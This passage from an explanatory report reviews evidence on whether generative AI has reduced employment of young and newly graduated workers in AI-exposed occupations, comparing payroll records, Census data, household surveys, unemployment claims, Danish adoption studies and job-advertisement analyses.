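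The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in that survey grew 2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's figure for a comparable period is 13 points. The gaps are similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. The sources differ on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did worse in ADP's data and much better in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of this difference. The rest might be due to jobs moving from ADP's customers to employers outside the sample, such as new small firms. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all young Americans, although there is good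 evidence of a fall in white-collar industries.

### Government records of hires and new graduates

Government records cover nearly all employers, not just one company's customers. *You're (not) Hired*, an April 2026 working paper by the Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker, uses records that match workers to employers. These records give workers' ages but not their occupations, so Tucker ranked each industry in each state by its exposure to AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12.4% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from fewer hires.

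The hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, but the same rate means fewer hires when firms employ fewer young workers. A firm with 100 young workers and a hiring rate of 40% hires 40 a year. If it shrinks to 88 young workers, a 40% rate gives about 35 hires a year, five fewer than before.

Tucker attributes at most a quarter of the relative fall, or about 3 of the 12.4 points, to changes in interest-rate policy, which don't appear to explain the sudden drop in hires. Tucker also found signs that some trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

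Using the same government records, Meng and Chen (2026) found in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that whether the decline comes mainly from fewer hires depends on how short jobs are counted. Someone who joins a firm in July and leaves in August counts as both a hire and a departure, with no effect on employment at the end of the quarter. The total decline is therefore the same with or without these jobs, but departures account for about four fifths of the recent relative decline if they are included, while falling hires account for about three fifths if they are not. ADP's sample excludes part-time workers and so probably has fewer of these short jobs, which means these results don't refute the finding that hiring drives the gap in ADP's data.

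Comparisons between occupations miss graduates who never find a first job. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census working paper from September, Tucker and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting graduates by degree subject. They linked degree records to employment and earnings records so they could follow people wherever they worked. According to Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Tucker's team divided subjects into ten groups based on the jobs earlier graduates had taken and the tasks AI could do in those jobs. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the subjects most exposed to AI, and nursing and education are among the least.

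After ChatGPT's release, graduates in the most exposed tenth became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that the economists compare this loss of earnings to the effect of graduating into a large recession. About half of the loss came from lower earnings within the industries that usually hire these graduates, and the rest from moves into worse-paid industries such as restaurants and retail. The losses shrink as graduates gain experience, but graduates from the most exposed subjects had not fully caught up by the end of the data.

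The 5.6% unemployment rate for recent graduates reported in Gioino (2026), *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, misses much of this harm because a computing graduate who waits tables isn't unemployed. Such moves also help to explain why pay looks steady in ADP's records, where the graduate would count as a worker in a less exposed occupation, earning a normal wage for it. Falling earnings within industries are harder to reconcile with ADP's figures. One possible explanation is that software companies are offering graduates junior support work instead of programming, or paying smaller bonuses, which ADP's measure of pay leaves out.

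Evidence on whole industries is mixed. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, calculated in February 2026 that total employment had grown by about 2.5% since autumn 2022 but fallen by 1% in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI and by 5% in computer systems design. In September, Dallas Fed economist Tucker Smith concluded in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026) that AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently.

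Johnston and Makridis reached the opposite result by comparing the same industry in different states. Texan oil companies, for example, employ more programmers and marketers than those in Oklahoma, so they are more exposed to AI. In Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, one of them reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's exposure went with about 7% more output and 4% more employment. If the comparison has isolated AI, this is the productivity effect. It is consistent with a fall among young workers, because a growing industry can add experienced staff while hiring fewer graduates.

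### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, object that the timing does not fit AI as the cause. They used monthly records of unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. Groups more exposed to AI usually have a much lower risk than the others, but in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, their risk began to rise and the gap narrowed sharply. Their risk levelled off after the release.

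The team analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study graduates, who often can't claim unemployment insurance. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. The later classes also got fewer well-paid jobs, which suggests a broad weakness in the job market for graduates.

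Several events in 2022 could have caused it. In March the US central bank began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in four decades. Job advertisements for software developers peaked early in the year, after a pandemic hiring boom, and then fell. A tax rule that took effect that year made companies spread the cost of research, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of deducting it at once. Frank and colleagues don't say which of these mattered most. When they allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the central bank's interest rate, the period after ChatGPT's release had no significant effect of its own.

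Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the trends diverged early. The position of exposed young workers relative to the least exposed improved by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office jobs moved online, and then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, while interest rates stabilised and then declined, which suggests that the end of the boom does not explain the whole fall.

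The two groups are partly measuring different things, since unemployment claims come from people who have lost a job, while ADP's gap comes from people firms never hired. The LinkedIn data cover new graduates, but they stop in December 2024, before the ADP gap reached its current size. On interest rates, Frank and colleagues compare exposed jobs with the national rate, which rose while much else was changing. Tucker's estimate of up to a quarter uses unexpected changes in policy, so it is a better guide to how much rates contributed.

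Frank and colleagues' objection rules out treating November 2022 as the date AI arrived in the labour market. They point out that models were improving before then and have improved faster since, and that employers may hire according to what they expect AI to do. But an early start is weak evidence about what has widened the gap since 2024, by which time AI could do far more.

They also found that graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks AI can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release, and slightly higher pay in exposed jobs. They compared graduates within the same broad field, so this can be consistent with the Census study. Computing graduates could do worse than nurses even if those with the most exposed computing courses did better than their classmates. The effects are small, and students choose their own courses, so the differences may partly reflect who took them.

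### The same pattern in earlier recessions

Young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen ranked industries by their current exposure to AI and applied that ranking to the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions and their aftermaths. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 in 21 states. The table shows their results, converted from logarithms to percentages.

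| Change in employment | 2001 episode | 2008–2009 episode | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative decline of the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

In the recent period, young workers' employment in exposed industries ended about 20% below where it would have been had it kept pace with other industries. For older workers, the shortfall was about 5%. Relative to older workers, the shortfall for young workers was therefore 16%, almost the same as in the two recessions. So in the industries now ranked as most exposed to AI, employment falls more for young workers than for older ones when employers cut back, whatever the reason.

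In both recessions, exposed industries also cut older workers. This time, older workers' employment in those industries appears to have grown slightly, although the estimate is imprecise, and there was no recession. When Meng and Chen made the same calculation for 30 periods between 2004 and 2019, outside the 2007–2009 recession, nearly all the results lay between −8% and +9%, so a fall of 16% is unusual for a growing economy. But when they shuffled the exposure scores among industries of the same broad type, about 12% of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large, so the decline may have more to do with the type of industry than with AI exposure.

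They also looked for the gap in the government's monthly household survey. The gap there was about 2% from ChatGPT's release to June 2025, then about 12% from July 2025 to September 2026. The survey is too small to have reliably detected a gap under about 11% in the earlier period, so the jump may be partly noise. The gap also shrinks to about 2%, indistinguishable from zero, if each occupation in each state counts equally. Even at its widest, the gap came entirely from growth in other occupations, while the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed.

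These results make it hard to tell from the age pattern alone whether AI is the cause, since employers seem to keep experienced staff and stop recruiting beginners whenever they are under financial pressure. Separating AI from other causes requires data on which employers use it, and the studies Meng and Chen cite that have such data disagree about whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior staff.

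## Household surveys and unemployment across the whole economy

Payroll records show which jobs employers fill, but not what happens to the people they don't hire. For that, economists use the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It covers around 100,000 people, and interviewers return to the same households for several months, so researchers can see individuals gain jobs, lose them or give up looking. People count as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one and have looked for one in the past four weeks. The labour force is everyone who is employed or unemployed in this sense.

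In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). These figures show no sign of mass job loss, but the rate can also fall when unemployed people stop looking for work. If 300,000 of them did so, it would drop from 4.0% to about 3.8% without anyone finding a job. The labour force shrank by 1 million over the year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). In November another 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, took the same figures as a sign of full employment, with few idle people left to hire.

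### How small the samples become

A sample of 100,000 is large enough to estimate the national unemployment rate but small for the groups at issue here, such as young workers in a particular occupation. About 62% of American adults are in the labour force, and about 9% of the labour force is aged 20 to 24, so the sample contains at most about 5,600 young workers. If they were spread evenly over 350 occupations, there would be 16 in each. One unemployed person among the 16 would put the group's unemployment rate at about 6%, and two would put it at over 12%.

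*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a January 2026 analysis for the Dallas Fed by Atkinson and Yamco, sorts all occupations into three groups and averages over 12 months to steady the figures. But the averaging delays any sign of a change.

Atkinson and Yamco also describe a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. The survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, not the one they want. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and used to work in a café counts as an unemployed café worker. If AI kept such graduates out of programming, their unemployment would show up among the occupations least exposed to AI. Atkinson and Yamco therefore don't use unemployed people's last occupations to measure exposure, although most studies that find no effect on unemployment do.

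### Studies that find little

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, regularly updates a tracker based on this survey. Its first edition, in October 2025, measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, a smaller share of people would work in the jobs most at risk. The researchers instead found broad stability. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the edition of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, and shifts in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

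The mix of occupations is worth tracking because it would change if people moved from office work to care work, even if total employment stayed the same. But it covers workers of all ages, so it can fail to show the fall in employment among young workers that appears in payroll records.

In *What is really happening to jobs?*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research divided workers into fifths by AI exposure and followed their unemployment rates. Since 2022 the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. The institute concludes that the whole labour market has softened and that AI's effect on total employment is probably small, though it thinks AI may explain part of the difficulty that new graduates face.

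Its calculation extends *AI and Jobs* (2025), a study by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organisation in Washington. People who lose their jobs and stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, so EIG also checked whether more workers exposed to AI were leaving the labour force within a year. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave, and the share leaving had been roughly flat since 2022. They weren't moving to other occupations more often either.

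In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), UCLA economists Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu looked for an effect of AI among graduates seeking their first job, where they thought it would be easiest to find. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and concentrated on June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so those months need to be compared with earlier summers. They also suspected that 2026 was the first year in which employers used AI widely enough for its effects to show.

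Unemployment among young graduates rose in June 2026 and then began to fall, as it usually does, and it didn't increase significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but 2026 was still not significantly worse than earlier years. The one warning sign was some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do from home.

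This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate hiring in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years, when most of the decline in the payroll records happened. Their average also covers graduates in all subjects. If only the most exposed tenth of graduates suffered the 5-point fall in employment that the Census Bureau study found, the average for all graduates would fall by half a point, which a survey of this size could easily miss.

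### Studies that find longer job searches

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed analysis from November, instead found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among young workers. This was because people from exposed occupations were taking longer to find new work, not because they were losing jobs faster.

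Longer job searches can raise unemployment a good deal without any extra layoffs. If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 25% of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles when as many people find jobs as lose them, at 1 ÷ (1 + 25), or about 3.8%. If only 20% find a job each month, it settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 4.8%.

The national figures for November 2026 partly fit this account. The number of people out of work for less than five weeks had fallen by 623,000 over the year, and 28% of the unemployed had been looking for 27 weeks or more. But long searches aren't confined to office workers. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) found that the long-term unemployed make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic in most age and education groups.

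Two Richmond Fed studies from August 2026 examine who is taking longer to find work. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) separates people who are almost always employed from those who are firmly in the labour force but lose jobs more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate among unemployed people fell by 13 percentage points for the first group and 2 for the second. In the recession after 2007 it fell by 19 and 10 points, so steady workers have done unusually badly this time compared with everyone else. The rate also fell most for people from occupations highly exposed to AI.

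AI doesn't necessarily explain most of the rise in unemployment, because a group's effect on the total depends on its size as well as its losses. If a tenth of the unemployed become 10 percentage points less likely to find a job, the overall job-finding rate falls by 1 point, compared with 1.5 points if half of them become 3 points less likely. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) did this calculation for July 2023 to March 2026 and found that exposed workers accounted for at most about a third of the fall in the rate of leaving unemployment, and less exposed workers for about half.

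Borovičková and Macaluso attribute the exposed workers' share to AI, although interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are possible explanations here too. The same gap opened briefly in the early 2000s. They link that episode to the spread of personal computers, but it also followed the dot-com collapse.

Unemployment insurance claims provide a record of job loss in California that doesn't depend on a survey. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, count new claims each month by the claimant's occupation. Up to May 2026 they found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI, and no significant rise in those occupations' share of claims compared with before the pandemic. Claims did rise after 2022 and stay high among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, in the technology sector, and in the San Francisco Bay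 Area, where the rise was sharp. By September the three-month average for exposed occupations was falling.

Most of this agrees with Kaymak, because a new unemployment claim records the loss of a job, not how long the person then searches for work. The exception is the Bay Area, where there is evidence of more layoffs, though technology firms' cuts after the pandemic could explain them without AI.

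### Why the results differ

| Study | Ranking of jobs | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIEPR | A 2021 exposure score | Most and least exposed fifths | Since 2022 | Unemployment rose about equally |
| Fairlie and Wu | None in the main test | Graduates with older graduates and with young non-graduates | Summer 2026 with the previous four years | No significant rise |
| Kaymak | Overlap of tasks with AI's capabilities | More and less exposed occupations | Since late 2022 | Unemployment rose more in exposed jobs |
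| Borovičková and Macaluso | Overlap of tasks with AI patents | Workers by exposure and steadiness of employment | Mainly since 2023 | Exposed workers leave unemployment more slowly |
| Atkinson and Yamco | Scores of Eloundou and colleagues | Ages 20–24 and 25–55, in three exposure groups | November 2022 to September 2025 | Fewer young entrants find exposed jobs |
| Hyman and colleagues | Potential and observed exposure | Claims now and before the pandemic | To May 2026 | No statewide rise, but increases in some groups |

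The exposure measures select very different people. The highly exposed include programmers, financial analysts and engineers under the patent measure. The largest occupations in the most exposed third under Eloundou and colleagues' scores are supervisors of shop staff, secretaries and customer service representatives. A slump in technology hiring would affect the first group much more than the second. In California, about 49,900 claims a month were classed as highly exposed in September using the measure of potential exposure, and about 65,300 using the measure of observed use. The Economic Innovation Group's *All Quiet on the AI Front* uses several measures, two of which showed unemployment rising slightly faster among exposed workers.

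The comparison group matters at least as much. In SIEPR's figures, unemployment rose by 0.77 points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 among the least exposed. This suggests that AI has had no effect only if a weaker economy would have raised unemployment equally in both groups. It usually doesn't, because manual workers, who are less exposed to AI, tend to lose their jobs first. If a slowdown of this size normally added 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth and 0.45 for the most exposed, the most exposed group's rise would be about 0.3 points larger than expected. This would reconcile SIEPR's result with Kaymak's, since something would be hurting exposed workers even though their unemployment rose no faster than other people's.

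A third source of disagreement is the starting date. Employers were short of staff in 2022, so nearly any measure of hiring looks worse when the comparison starts there. Atkinson and Yamco found that by September 2025 the job-finding rates of unemployed people were close to their 2016–2019 averages or slightly below them. Most groups had lost the gains of 2022, but the rate for young people in the most exposed group fell without having risen much first. Nemecek, writing for SSTI, an American organisation that promotes innovation policy, cites Cleveland Fed research in which young graduates' job-finding rates had already been declining since 2000.

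The Dallas and Richmond studies also seem to contradict each other about newcomers, but they counted different groups. Atkinson and Yamco found that the main problem was that fewer young people were moving straight from outside the labour force into exposed jobs. Among young entrants, the rate of finding such a job within the first month had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. Borovičková and Macaluso found only a modest fall for new entrants and set them aside, but they counted only entrants, of all ages, who were already unemployed and searching. A student who goes directly from university to a desk job is never unemployed, so a fall in such moves doesn't appear in their figures.

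Even the Dallas result implies a small effect on national unemployment. The share of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% to 15.5% between November 2022 and September 2025. This age group makes up about 9% of the labour force, so the 0.9-point fall would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, even if everyone affected became unemployed.

### What the null results can rule out

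The larger the effect these studies could have missed, the less weight their null results deserve. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) assessed how large that effect could be by comparing the studies' margins of error with the time workers say AI saves them.

From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. That is about 0.35 hours saved per hour of work with AI, or 0.36 for the dates of the Yale comparison.

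Meng and Chen then consider an extreme case in which employers cut staff by the full amount of time saved and cheaper output brings in no extra customers. An occupation in which people did 10% of their work with AI would then need about 3.6% fewer workers. Meng and Chen express this as an employment response of 0.36 per unit of AI time, where 0 would mean that AI had no net effect on employment.

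The calculation also requires an estimate of how much more the exposed occupations use AI. It assumes that the share of hours an occupation spends using AI is proportional to its Anthropic usage score. On that assumption, the share of work done with AI was about 13 percentage points higher in the exposed group in the Yale comparison than in the less exposed group. If every hour saved became lost employment, the exposed group's employment should have fallen by about 4.6% relative to the less exposed group (13 × 0.36).

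Meng and Chen repeated the Yale comparison on the household survey, using data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment grew about 1% more in the exposed group than in the other group, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from a 5% fall to a rise of nearly 8%. If every hour saved by AI had become lost employment, the predicted fall would be 4.6%, which is inside that range. The study found no effect, but it can't rule out that possibility.

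Repeating an earlier comparison by Chandar gave the same answer, with a limit of 0.45 and an extreme case of 0.35. A third test, using the government's employer survey, which covers 686 occupations, couldn't exclude the extreme case either. The test's standard error, a measure of imprecision, would have to fall by 51–64% to exclude it.

The highest reported saving, 2.2% of hours, is equivalent to the labour of roughly 3.6 million of the about 165 million Americans in work. This figure is a limit on what the comparison can detect, not an estimate of jobs lost. The best estimate from the same data is a slight gain for exposed occupations. Other evidence also makes a loss of 3.6 million jobs unlikely, since that is more than half the number of people now unemployed, although some of those who lost jobs would have moved to other work or stopped looking.

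The extreme case is only just inside the range, so the result is sensitive to technical choices. An earlier version of one test, which removed the 2015 to 2019 trend, excluded the extreme case. When Meng and Chen increased the number of simulations behind the interval from 499 to nearly 2 million, the test no longer excluded it, and the limit was 0.38. They disclose that they chose their rule for which occupations to include, at least 50 survey records a quarter, after seeing the results.

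Meng and Chen list other assumptions that could fail: that employment responds to AI in the same way in every occupation, that the people in the time-use survey resemble those in the employment data, and that displaced workers don't move into the comparison group. Most important, the time workers spend using AI may not be proportional to the usage score. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI hours rose with the score only about a quarter as steeply as the assumption requires. Meng and Chen treat this result as descriptive, since broad groups can't establish the pattern for single occupations. If it held for them too, exposed and unexposed workers would use AI in more similar amounts, and we could learn even less from comparing them.

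They also tested unemployment directly and found that it rose 0.2 percentage points more among the most exposed workers between November 2022 and January 2026, too little to distinguish from zero. Over an equally long period starting in November 2015, before generative AI was available, the same calculation gives 0.3 points. So a gap of a few tenths of a point in either direction, the size at issue between SIEPR and Kaymak, is within this survey's ordinary movement.

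### The missing white-collar jobs

If longer searches and fewer first jobs are the main symptoms, the damage should appear as jobs that were never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), an Axios article from November, describes an attempt by the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US to count them. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

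The 1.5 million shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. It is about 4.5% of the expected total, so there would be no gap if the trend in white-collar employment after 2019 were about two thirds of a percentage point a year lower. Slower growth is plausible when the labour force is shrinking. The fall of 700,000 is firmer because it doesn't depend on a trend, but it is measured from April 2023, soon after the pandemic hiring boom. The researchers name the end of that boom and higher interest rates as possible causes.

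One of their findings is more specific to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills in job advertisements. That measure shows what employers ask for, not whether they have automated anything, and it may partly reflect which places have many technology companies.

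Estimates of AI's effect on unemployment across the whole economy are much smaller than the gap in white-collar jobs. The investment bank Morgan Stanley calculated that AI had added 0.15 percentage points to US unemployment, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Is Starting To Push Young Workers Out Of The Job Market* (2026). That is about 260,000 people, equal to about a sixth of the 1.5 million missing jobs. The Dallas Fed's ceiling of 0.1 points comes to about 170,000 people. Neither figure includes graduates who took restaurant work instead of office jobs, so the number of office jobs that AI has prevented could be considerably higher.

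## Firms that adopted AI, and what employers report

An exposure score is the same for every accountant, whether or not their employer uses AI. A more direct test compares employers that have adopted AI with similar employers that have not. If AI explained the fall in young workers' jobs, the fall should be larger among adopters, whereas a fall caused by higher interest rates should appear in both groups.

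Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't can mislead, because companies choose whether to adopt it and those already growing often do so first. A software firm that was expanding by 10% a year when it bought a chatbot will hire more people than a shrinking rival even if the chatbot has no effect on hiring. Researchers can partly check for this by seeing whether employment was following the same trend in both groups before adoption.

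Researchers struggle to find out which firms have adopted AI. Few companies publish a list of the software they use, so studies rely on surveys or on clues such as job advertisements that mention AI. Employees often use chatbots without being told to, so a company with no AI policy may still have many users.

Adopters can also take business from their rivals. Suppose two firms employ 100 people each. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and grows to 110 people, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 90. The adopter now employs 22% more people than its rival, but together the two firms still employ 200. Comparing the two firms can also miss job losses. If both stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, the comparison shows no effect.

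### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

The most detailed comparison of this kind is Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), which linked surveys of workers to official records of their pay, hours and occupations. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported minimal economic effects. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, and Danish workers use AI at similar rates, so the results may also apply to the United States.

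Denmark's national statistics office invited 115,000 workers to take part in a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 completed it each time. All the workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accounting, customer support, journalism and teaching. The 2024 responses came from 7,000 workplaces. By then, about 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, another 21% allowed it and about 6% banned it.

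| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work | Workers who used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| Encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and trained staff | 93% | 28% |

Chatbots had also created new tasks for about 17% of users at workplaces with some AI initiative, compared with 8% at workplaces without one. Some marketing staff now refine AI's drafts of advertising copy, and software developers adapt coding assistants to their projects. Roughly a third of the new tasks involve checking AI's output or making sure its use complies with rules. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new work, mostly because their students were using AI.

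These are the kind of new tasks that produce the reinstatement effect, but most were added to existing jobs, so a company can gain new tasks without adding employees. Among users who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other parts of their job, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

### Pay, hours and young workers in Denmark

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers in the same occupation who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. But the encouraged users were already earning more before ChatGPT was released. After accounting for that, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours in the two years after the release, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and people who said they saved over an hour a day. Among users, 97.7%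 said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Hours worked also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere, again within a margin of 2%. People who had worked there before ChatGPT did not lose hours either, even when Humlum and Vestergaard tracked them to new employers. Estimates for single occupations, such as software developers, are much less precise, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect in one of them.

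As in the American payroll studies, early-career employment has fallen in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, but it fell no faster where employers encouraged AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point on young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. Because 43% of workplaces encouraged use, AI adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from roughly 8%, so adoption explains less than a quarter of the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy, or hiring freezes by firms that expected AI to do more, may explain the rest.

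Most of the usual objections to adoption studies are weaker here. Adopting employers were slightly younger, more productive and more often private, but these characteristics explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, so growing firms don't seem to account for the result. Adopters also don't appear to have taken staff from their rivals, since their own employment hardly changed. These findings don't address anticipation, though, because a company can stop hiring graduates before it uses any AI.

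The measure of adoption is a bigger problem, because the comparison group was using AI too. Four in ten workers at employers with no AI initiative had used a chatbot. The share of daily users was 11 percentage points higher where employers encouraged use and 21 points higher where they also provided tools and training. If only daily use affects staffing, firms could need 10–18% fewer hours from each daily user while total hours at the workplace fell by only about 2%. The study could barely detect a fall that small, even though the effect on daily users would be large.

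The records also end in December 2024. They cover workplaces where people consulted chatbots, and provide little evidence about companies that have since given AI whole tasks to complete by itself.

The one clear change was that chatbot users moved into new occupations more than non-users did. By December 2024 the difference in hours shifted was about 4% of a full-time job. The movers' earnings had grown 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but people new to an occupation may also find chatbots more useful. The earnings gap is weak evidence of AI's effect, because people often change occupation to get better pay.

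### Young workers at American and other European firms

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger reached a different result for the United States, according to ProMarket, a publication from the University of Chicago's business school. They used résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for people to build generative AI into its operations. Junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms compared with others, while senior employment hardly changed. Most of the fall was in jobs exposed to AI and came from slower hiring, not more departures. Employers also removed tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior staff.

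Financial pressure at the adopting firms could also hurt juniors more than seniors, as earlier recessions did. Technology firms are a particular concern because they cut back after the pandemic and are more likely than most to advertise for AI specialists.

The Danish and American results may differ because the studies define adoption differently. An American firm that bought every employee a chatbot but never advertised for an AI specialist would count as a non-adopter. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements capture the use of ordinary tools such as chatbots. But advertisements probably do identify the firms that invest most in AI and are most likely to reorganise around it. Both results could be right if encouraging staff to use a chatbot doesn't change staff numbers but reorganising a department around AI removes some of its junior jobs.

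Baird and colleagues (2026) found a positive link between AI adoption and entry-level hiring, the opposite of the American result. Higher productivity from AI could explain the link, because firms that do more business need more recruits. The link would also appear if firms that were already growing adopted AI early.

Evidence from elsewhere in Europe also relies mostly on exposure to AI. In Sweden, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of jobs had fallen by 5.5% by the first half of 2025, after adjusting for changes at each employer, while employment of the oldest workers had risen by 1.3%. Higher interest rates explain part of the fall in Swedish job advertisements. ProMarket reports that the Swedish decline, like the American one, came mainly from slower hiring. It also affected young women more, because many of them work in payroll and administration. British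 evidence also links exposure to lower employment, but the link is much weaker. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure is associated with 0.3% lower employment.

### How employers rewrite jobs

A company can also keep an occupation and change what people in it do. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured this by having a language model list the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements placed between January 2021 and June 2025. The model then rated the tasks by how much time AI could save. Each advertisement got its own exposure score, so two accounting jobs could score differently.

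They then divided the change in average exposure into the part that came from advertising different jobs and the part that came from changing the tasks within them. Suppose a company places 60 advertisements for analysts, whose tasks are 50% exposed, and 40 for site managers, whose tasks are 10% exposed. Average exposure is 34%. Later it places 50 of each, and has removed enough drafting from the analysts' role to cut its exposure to 40%, so the average falls 9 points to 25%. The change in the mix of jobs alone would have lowered it by 4 points, and the change in the analysts' tasks alone by 6, with an overlap of one point.

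In the data, average exposure to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure, rewritten jobs for 39%, and the combination of the two for the rest. Changes in the mix accounted for 71% of the fall among senior jobs. Among junior jobs, employers both changed the mix and rewrote the jobs.

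This research doesn't identify which firms used AI. The peak in early 2022 coincides with the end of the technology hiring boom, which alone could have led firms to advertise fewer exposed jobs. Interest rates don't explain well why employers removed tasks suited to AI from the jobs they continued to advertise, though an employer can edit an advertisement without changing the work. Studies that give each occupation a fixed exposure score would miss these changes.

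### What executives say in surveys

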